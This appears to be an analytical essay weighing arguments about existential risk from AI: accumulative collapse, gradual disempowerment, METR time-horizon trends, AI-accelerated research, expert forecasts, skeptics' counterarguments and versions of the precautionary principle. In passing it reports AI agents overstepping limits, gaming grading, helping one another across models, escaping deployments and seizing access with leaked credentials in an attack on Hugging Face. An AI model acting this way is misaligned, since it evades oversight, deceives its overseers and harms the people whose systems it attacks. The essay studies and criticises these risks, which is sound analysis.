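If new damage d is 5 points and the repair rate r is 20%, damage levels off at 25 points. If r falls to 5%, damage keeps rising toward 100. With a collapse threshold of 60 points, the first society would never collapse and the second eventually would, although AI harmed both at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires more than evidence that AI does many kinds of harm. The harms must also weaken people's ability to repair them or arrive faster than people can learn to respond.

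A critic might add that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global within months. But the pandemic also supports the critic. It disrupted almost every country, and almost all of them recovered, partly because connected societies could share vaccines and information. The 2040 scenario makes a global catastrophe believable, but gives little reason to think the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which the argument supports much better.

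### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argues that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without causing a collapse itself. They take the idea of a risk factor from Ord, whose definition includes anything that leaves people less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers. It need not threaten humanity directly, but it may push governments toward using nuclear weapons or developing worse ones.

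They describe several ways AI could lead to dangers of this kind. The clearest involves relations between states. Governments come to believe that they are in a race for AI, whether or not they are. They then trust one another less, have less patience for safety precautions and spend more on autonomous weapons. This raises the chance of armed conflict and uses up money and diplomatic effort that could have gone toward reducing other dangers. AI doesn't have to work very well for this to happen, as long as governments believe it will decide the balance of power.

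Another possible contributor is the power of technology companies that are too large and too global for one government to regulate easily. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. AI surveillance also gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Taken far enough, this could help a government make itself impossible to remove. If such an inescapable dystopia covered the world, it would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Facial recognition in a few countries is a long way from that.

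The main limitation of this argument is that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen chose to set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk, such as helping people plan and coordinate a response, and did not try to estimate the net effect. Whether present AI has made humanity's survival less likely depends on that net effect. If AI worsened a crisis between nuclear powers but also gave doctors a month's extra warning of a pandemic, we could not tell from a list of harmful paths alone whether people were safer.

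### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of the erosion argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions without any AI system attempting a takeover. The paper starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have so far needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives even selfish rulers and owners some reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

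AI could weaken institutions' dependence on people one job at a time. Each company or ministry that replaces people with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, so its rivals have to do the same. As institutions need people less, people lose bargaining power. They can still vote and choose what to buy, but their votes and spending have less effect. The losses also reinforce one another across institutions. Those who control the automated economy can buy political influence and use AI-made media to shape what the public wants from politics. By the time most people want to reverse the change, they may have no way left to force institutions to respond.

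Oil-rich states are an imperfect precedent. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't need to tax its citizens and is often less responsive to them. Norway, however, became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. If AI resembles oil in this respect, the outcome will depend heavily on laws that countries pass before they stop needing most people's labour.

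If this catastrophe were permanent, it would be existential even if nobody died, because humanity would have lost the power to decide its own future. Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish, because a gradual change gives people years in which they still hold real power and can see what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that a country that kept people in charge of slower, more expensive institutions might fall behind competing countries, so its citizens could see the danger clearly and still hesitate to act alone.

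The argument also applies less to present systems than it might seem, because they have at most begun its first step. It requires AI that can take over most human work, including much of the judgement, though not AI with aims of its own. The agents of late 2026 can complete long programming projects, but they can also design tests that METR's staff consider useless.

### Can anyone test these accounts?

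Accounts of slow erosion risk being impossible to disprove, because a supporter could treat any bad news as evidence that harm is accumulating and a quiet decade as evidence of hidden fragility. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader version of this criticism. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, mostly about systems escaping human control, and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, so reviewers can judge only how plausible the background assumptions are.

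Kasirzadeh accepts that cumulative effects are hard to track, but regards the account's complexity as a strength because real societies are complex too. That is a weak reply by itself, since a complicated account can still be wrong, and it is useful only if someone can tell when it is. Kasirzadeh more helpfully suggests that researchers could build simulations, check them against past events and monitor society for signs that it is approaching a threshold. Researchers have not yet done this for the accumulative hypothesis.

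Some of the early steps seem testable. If AI is reducing society's ability to repair itself, countries that use a lot of AI should take longer than they used to to recover from similar shocks, such as a banking crisis or a major power cut. If gradual disempowerment has begun, wages should make up a shrinking share of national income, governments should depend less on taxing work, and laws should follow public opinion less closely. None of these measures would be decisive, because each can change for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI spread widely for ten years and all of them held steady, both accounts would look considerably weaker.

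No such test could cover the last step, because nobody can observe an irreversible collapse and then revise the theory. The same is true of nuclear winter, but governments take that risk seriously because scientists can check the individual steps, such as how smoke behaves in the upper atmosphere. No one has yet checked any step in the erosion accounts as carefully.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

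In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raised a different objection, in response to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers have limited attention, they argued, so making extinction a global priority would leave less effort for addressing surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and military misuse, all of which are happening or close to happening. They also expected plenty of warning, because AI would need people for energy, chips and repairs until machines ran the whole economy, and each step toward that would give people a chance to intervene.

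The point about dependence is a good argument against a sudden machine takeover, but it doesn't address misuse, where the attacker is human, or gradual disempowerment, where people willingly take each of those steps because it saves money. After two months of missed or misjudged warnings at OpenAI, it is also harder to assume that people will act on the warnings they receive.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also put urgent harms first, but expected that we would eventually have to face the existential problem. Its case for waiting relied on the state of AI in July 2025, when it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Someone who accepts Brookings' reasoning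 should now give the existential problem more attention than Brookings did.

One objection to talk of existential risk is that it crowds out other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showing news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against the objection as a claim about public opinion. The objection could still hold for legislation, because a parliament may have time for only one AI bill, whereas a survey respondent can worry about both kinds of harm.

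Another reply, from the accumulative view, is that if surveillance and disinformation can add to existential risk, then people working against them are also working against existential risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about. This reply has some merit, since Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcomes to how people are building AI into society now, which is close to what Kasirzadeh wants to monitor. But it doesn't justify ranking present harms by their contribution to extinction. A man arrested because of a faulty facial match has suffered a serious wrong, even if his case has no effect on humanity's survival.

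Some measures serve both purposes. Better hospital security protects patients from criminals now and from more capable AI agents later. Other measures serve one aim at the expense of the other, and limits on open-weight models are the hardest case. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on releasing models could make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Researchers who study bias often need to examine a model's parameters directly, and a rule that stopped attackers from downloading them would also stop these researchers, unless the law gave them access another way.

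## How quickly could the danger grow?

AI agents' time horizons have been doubling about every four months. The European Union proposed its AI Act more than five years before it could enforce the law against makers of general-purpose models. If danger grew as fast as time horizons, most laws would arrive late. But a longer horizon doesn't always mean more danger, and some computer scientists expect AI's real-world power to grow far more slowly than its test scores.

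### How fast time horizons are growing

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. That is a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling every 3.2 months.

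The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites seven months for the older trend and four for the more recent one. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for November. Estimates from short periods rest on few models, so the difference between three months and four may be mostly noise.

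The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the growth rate would not change. An error that affected only the hardest tasks could change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out without more data from METR.

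The curve doesn't show when growth will slow, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like steady doubling. METR explains that small changes in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of where such a curve levels off. The trend is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next several months but a poor one for the next several years.

### From a week of work to a month

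If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given threshold is

T = d × log₂(H / h)

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it would reach a threshold H in d × log₂(H/h) months, where h is the present horizon and d is the doubling time in months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week. A threshold of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 8 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 14 months if it doubles every seven.

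The table repeats the calculation with other starting points.

| Present horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, the most METR's older test could measure reliably | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 17 hours, if 40 is 2.3 times too high | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 92 hours, if 40 is 2.3 times too low | 0.9 | 3 months | 6 months |
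| 1.2 hours, if real work is 33 times harder | 7.1 | 28 months | 50 months |

ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error that large shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

The last row uses Naam's comparison between METR-style horizons and OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. This estimate is rough because Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate, not 50%. It also assumes that the horizon for real work grows as fast as the horizon for test tasks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, so even 50 months could be too short.

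The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, 64 months later. That is four to eight times as long as the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and longer than any estimate in the table. In 64 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months doubles nine times, and one that doubles every four months doubles 16 times.

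The comparison is a little unfair to the EU because its original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and companies' duties under them began in August 2025. Yet the year between the start of those duties and the power to enforce them is alone about as long as GPT-6 Astra's successors may need to reach month-long tasks. Dickinson, in *AI explained*, a summary of the UN panel's report, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers want reliable evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it.

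### Why a time horizon is not a measure of danger

Nobody has worked out what time horizon an agent would need to survive a determined attempt to shut it down, and 167 hours is not a known threshold. The answer would depend as much on the people trying to stop the agent as on the agent itself. Escaping would also require stealth and strategy, and agents are worse at these than at METR's software tasks.

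A model that can do longer tasks can also be safer. GPT-6 Astra can do longer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it overstepped its limits far less often in OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible tasks. If that result holds outside tests, a typical run of Astra is less dangerous than a typical run of Sol.

Danger can also rise faster than the horizon. The horizon describes one agent working alone, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Companies can run many more agents without improving any model. A small improvement can also matter a lot if it lets an agent earn slightly more than it costs to run or find the one flaw that gets it past a barrier. The lead-time calculation is therefore best used to estimate how soon today's tests and rules will be out of date, since it can't give a date for a catastrophe.

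### How much of AI research do AI systems do?

The trend could speed up if AI systems do more of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Companies already use AI for much of this work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always more useful.

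Other figures from Anthropic come closer to measuring research, but each has a weakness. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Mythos Preview also made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

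In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them by the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

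Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. So models can often spot a way out of a mistake, but they are not yet better than good researchers at directing research.

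The best evidence on the overall effect comes from outside the company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, because it covers only abilities at well-specified tasks.

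The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

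Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That is a legitimate reason, but Anthropic had also made its progress sound slower in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible.

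OpenAI has published less, but Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every day of human work. This figure measures how much work the agents did, not how useful it was. OpenAI also said that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

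### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

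Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour and computing power matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for methods improving only two to three times as fast, which gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports tend to overstate gains. The labour needed also depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for 70% and computing power for 30%, tripling the rate of improvement would take only about five times as much labour.

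Cotra calculates that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

But research can be fast without continuing to accelerate. Suppose the next big improvement in AI takes 12 months. If each later improvement takes 80% as long as the one before, the first five take about 40 months in total, and any number of improvements would arrive before month 60. If each takes 120% as long, because the remaining problems are harder, the first five take about 89 months and progress keeps slowing. METR's finding that the past year was quick doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth.

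In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an "intelligence explosion" will follow. He argues that a doubling of progress without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also emerge only when companies train much larger models, which takes time however many researchers they have.

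People may also be a bottleneck. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry could let Claude review the code, which would remove the bottleneck but also one of the remaining human checks.

The public data on time horizons show less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. Growth twice as fast would have cut the doubling time from four months to two, but the November figure was 3.6 months. That figure covers other companies and may average over a longer period, so it doesn't contradict METR's assessment, but it is still a reason not to halve the lead times in the table.

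### What the forecasters are forecasting

Several prominent warnings in the autumn of 2026 sounded alike but concerned different events. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported.

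In an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions, estimated existential risks.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Agents able to take over the internet | By March to September 2027 | None given |
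| Christiano | AI takeover | By late 2029 | "High risk" |
| Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2036 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Amodei warns that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could create a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Humanity could recover from that, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing afterward. Hubinger's 10% forecast is of an existential catastrophe, but he considers the risk from existing models low, so nearly all of the 10% must come from systems that don't exist yet. Christiano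 was describing a takeover, which people might survive. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

Company leaders have mixed interests in making such warnings. Saying that a product may soon be able to seize the internet advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones. Amodei also published his essay weeks before Anthropic filed to go public. But he was asking his own industry to slow down, which would cost his company money. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar appeal in *An Alien Mind*. He expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both men have seen unpublished results, so we can't dismiss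 them as uninformed, but outsiders can't check what they saw.

The surveys avoid some of these conflicts of interest but have other problems. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly shows how much the wording affected the answers. The superforecasters had better forecasting records than most people, but not on AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

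That mistake is a reason to expect faster progress than the superforecasters did, but not necessarily a much higher chance of extinction. They could be wrong about how soon a machine will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that killing everyone is extremely difficult. None of these probabilities comes from a tested model of how a catastrophe would happen, so I would not treat the difference between 3% and 10% as meaningful.

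Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. The first argument is weak because many intelligent people have done terrible things. The second is better, but defenders would need AI systems that reliably worked for them, and the July incident showed that agents running on different models can help each other.

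### The argument that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that the danger will grow more slowly. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

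They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital can't let a program treat patients just because it passes a medical exam. The hospital needs evidence from real patients, which takes time to collect however capable the program is. Companies tested self-driving cars on public roads for years with supervising drivers before removing them. On this view, a system gains responsibility in stages, and one that badly misunderstood its instructions would lose people's trust long before anyone gave it control of something vital.

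Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. Humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have improved, and people can use AI as a tool too. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with AI tools at forecasting or persuasion, which they consider two of the most important abilities for gaining power. Forecasting is limited because the world is partly random, and persuasion is limited because people resist acting against their own interests. They expect much of human work to shift to supervising AI, with methods such as audits, monitoring and narrow permissions.

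Some evidence from 2026 supports them, including the poor judgement models showed in METR's November update and their much shorter time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. Anthropic, whose forecasts are far more dramatic, agrees that a more intelligent machine can't learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use.

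The argument about slow adoption does not fit software well. In little more than a year, Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. GitHub, a website where programmers store code, received about one billion code changes in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. Many of those changes may be worthless, but programmers and companies have not waited decades to change how they work.

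More seriously, some routes to catastrophe don't depend on adoption. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a few companies that build AI, want to use it and don't need permission from a hospital or regulator. Attackers will use a tool before it is reliable enough for a bank. The argument about earning trust in stages also depends on people giving AI systems power, but the agents in July took it using credentials they had found online.

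Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that narrower permissions and working monitors, the ordinary controls they recommend, would probably have stopped those agents. Their argument is therefore strongest against gradual disempowerment, which requires institutions throughout society to replace people with AI. It is less reassuring about misuse, or about agents escaping from the companies that build them.

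### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level intelligence. They produce text one fragment at a time, and he argues that each fragment carries some chance of error. If that chance is e and the errors are independent, an answer of n fragments has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct, which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. By this argument, language models should fail at long tasks.

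LeCun also thinks AI systems can't learn enough from text alone. By the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text, and has learned how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed building systems around a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms, without predicting every detail. Such a system could compare several plans before acting. If he is right, making language models larger will eventually stop helping, and dangerous autonomy will require a new kind of system. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, much as Amodei and Pachocki have in theirs.

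The argument about errors assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, but agents now correct theirs well enough to finish tasks that take people a week. The claim that language models can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works also looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has achieved a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's game-like tests.

LeCun may still be right about physical work. A programming agent can try a hundred fixes in an hour and check each one, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. Such limits would make it harder for AI systems to run power stations or laboratories, and so to survive, without people, but they would not prevent a cyberattack. As Pachocki points out, an AI system doesn't have to match all human abilities to be very dangerous, only enough of them.

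Even if language models can improve only so far, that may not delay the danger for long. In Anthropic's account of how progress might stall, which is close to LeCun's view, further progress could require a new idea to replace the basic design that all leading models now share. Finding that idea might take people many years. But companies already use language models to run research experiments much faster than people can, and those models could help find it.

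## Is precaution justified before the danger exists?

A government that waits until AI can cause an existential catastrophe may have no time left to respond, but acting sooner will restrict a useful technology because of a danger that may never arrive. Laws often take years to write, while AI agents may need only months to reach the next level of ability. This is a strong reason to start early with reversible measures that impose little burden. The case for a ban is weaker, because a ban could create dangers of its own and would be far more burdensome if the danger from AI turned out to be small.

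### Versions of the precautionary principle

People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. The philosopher Neil Manson observed in 2002 that each rule specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should then do. For example, a rule might require regulators to keep a chemical out of food if it could cause cancer and animal tests suggest that it does. The rule would cover many more chemicals if mere suspicion were enough, and it would cost much less to follow if it required only a warning label.

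The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This is weaker than it sounds, because a government can still refuse to act if a measure costs too much for the good it would do.

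The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, is stricter. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Under it, decision-makers should consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

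The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" precautionary principle (2006) to identify when strong precaution is rational. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road to collect a prize, because they might be killed on the way. Gardiner would therefore use it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have realistic outcomes that nobody could accept.

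Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which involves two tests. Consistency requires that a rule that recommends a precaution not also give a reason to reject it. Efficiency requires people to choose the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he accepts a narrow version for catastrophes. He argues that when people face a possible catastrophe and can't estimate its probability, they may reasonably choose the policy with the least bad worst case, but that they must also count the policy's costs and any catastrophes it could cause.

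### What the versions imply for AI

Suppose a government is considering two measures. One would require AI companies to monitor the agents they run internally and report serious incidents. The other would ban training any model more capable than today's best.

| Rule | Monitoring and incident reports | Ban on training more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 15, *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* | Yes | Only if the ban is cost-effective |
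| *Wingspread Statement* | Yes | Probably, until companies prove their models safe |
| Gardiner | Yes | Only if people care little about what AI could add to their lives |
| Steel | Yes | Not if enforcing the ban could plausibly cause a catastrophe too |
| Sunstein | Yes | Depends on the ban's own costs and risks |

Monitoring is easy to justify under these rules because its burden is small compared with the possible harm. The rules require some reason to think that present AI systems or their successors might cause an existential catastrophe, but not proof that a present system could. The attack on Hugging Face and METR's findings about rogue deployments provide such a reason.

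They differ on the ban. Under the *Wingspread Statement*, the result depends on what counts as proof. If a company had to show beyond serious doubt that its model could never contribute to a catastrophe, no company could train a new one, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a company only had to rate the risk as "low" itself, the rule would restrict few companies, if any.

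Gardiner's conditions are easier to apply. The lack of reliable probabilities is clear from how widely experts' forecasts vary. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is more difficult. A healthy, content person may care little about what better AI could offer, but someone with an incurable disease may care about it more than anything else. The condition fits monitoring much better, because monitoring requires giving up only some money and speed.

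### One model or all of them?

People who agree on a version of the precautionary principle can still disagree about what to apply it to. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, argues that the principle can give opposite answers for a single decision about AI and for all such decisions taken together. One slightly better model adds very little risk and may be very useful, so the principle allows it. The same reasoning allows each later model, even though the principle could forbid the whole series.

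Suppose each new model carries a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who looks at one model at a time will probably approve each one. After 100 models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%. The regulator might never have accepted that risk if asked about all 100 models at the start, even though no single approval obviously went too far.

Vredenburgh doubts that a principle of rationality can settle which scope is right, and expects politicians to choose a short-term one, as they often have with climate change. A regulator can address part of the problem by deciding in advance how much total risk to accept over a period and counting each model's risk against that total. This requires at least a rough estimate of the risk from each model, which makes better measurement more valuable.

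### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objects to strong forms of the precautionary principle mainly because they lead to paralysis. Almost every choice carries some risk, including the choice to be careful. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. A principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

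Manson makes a similar argument about rules that respond to the mere possibility of catastrophe. People can imagine ways for a precaution to cause a catastrophe too. For example, a ban on advanced AI might lead to nuclear war between a country that enforces it and one that cheats. A rule against anything that could conceivably destroy humanity would therefore forbid the ban as well.

Some of the dangers of a ban are real. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways that a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance more suddenly once the pause ended. Governments might build controls strong enough to enforce a pause and then use them for other purposes, at worst to create an inescapable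 worldwide dictatorship.

Steel's consistency test is the best answer to the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. It requires the same standard of evidence for the harms a precaution might cause as for the danger it is meant to prevent. If a plausible mechanism is enough to count AI takeover as a threat, it is also enough to count a war over enforcing a ban, so the rule can't recommend a ban that might cause one. A requirement to monitor agents passes the test because nobody has described a plausible way for monitoring to end civilisation. Paralysis is therefore a serious problem for a rule that forbids any action that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, but not for one that holds all dangers to the same standard of evidence.

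A drawback of the consistency test is that people who want to block a precaution can usually find some way it might go wrong. Someone then has to judge which danger is larger, a judgment the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that people could use a tiny probability of a vast harm to justify almost anything. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. He assumed that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives, so a one-in-100-million chance of saving them is worth 100 million lives on average. A government that took this literally would let a million people die to fund a project that would almost certainly achieve nothing.

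In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls writing in 2016 that he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians using Bostrom's claim as a guide to policy. Yet he thinks advanced AI could kill him within a few years.

People can take existential risk seriously without counting 10¹⁶ future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They say that appealing to the number of future people "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that a democratic government therefore can't base its policy on it.

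Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also justifies spending only modest amounts to remove tiny risks. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent per person, or about $3.4 million for 340 million Americans. That might pay for a few researchers, but it would not come close to justifying a ban on a major technology.

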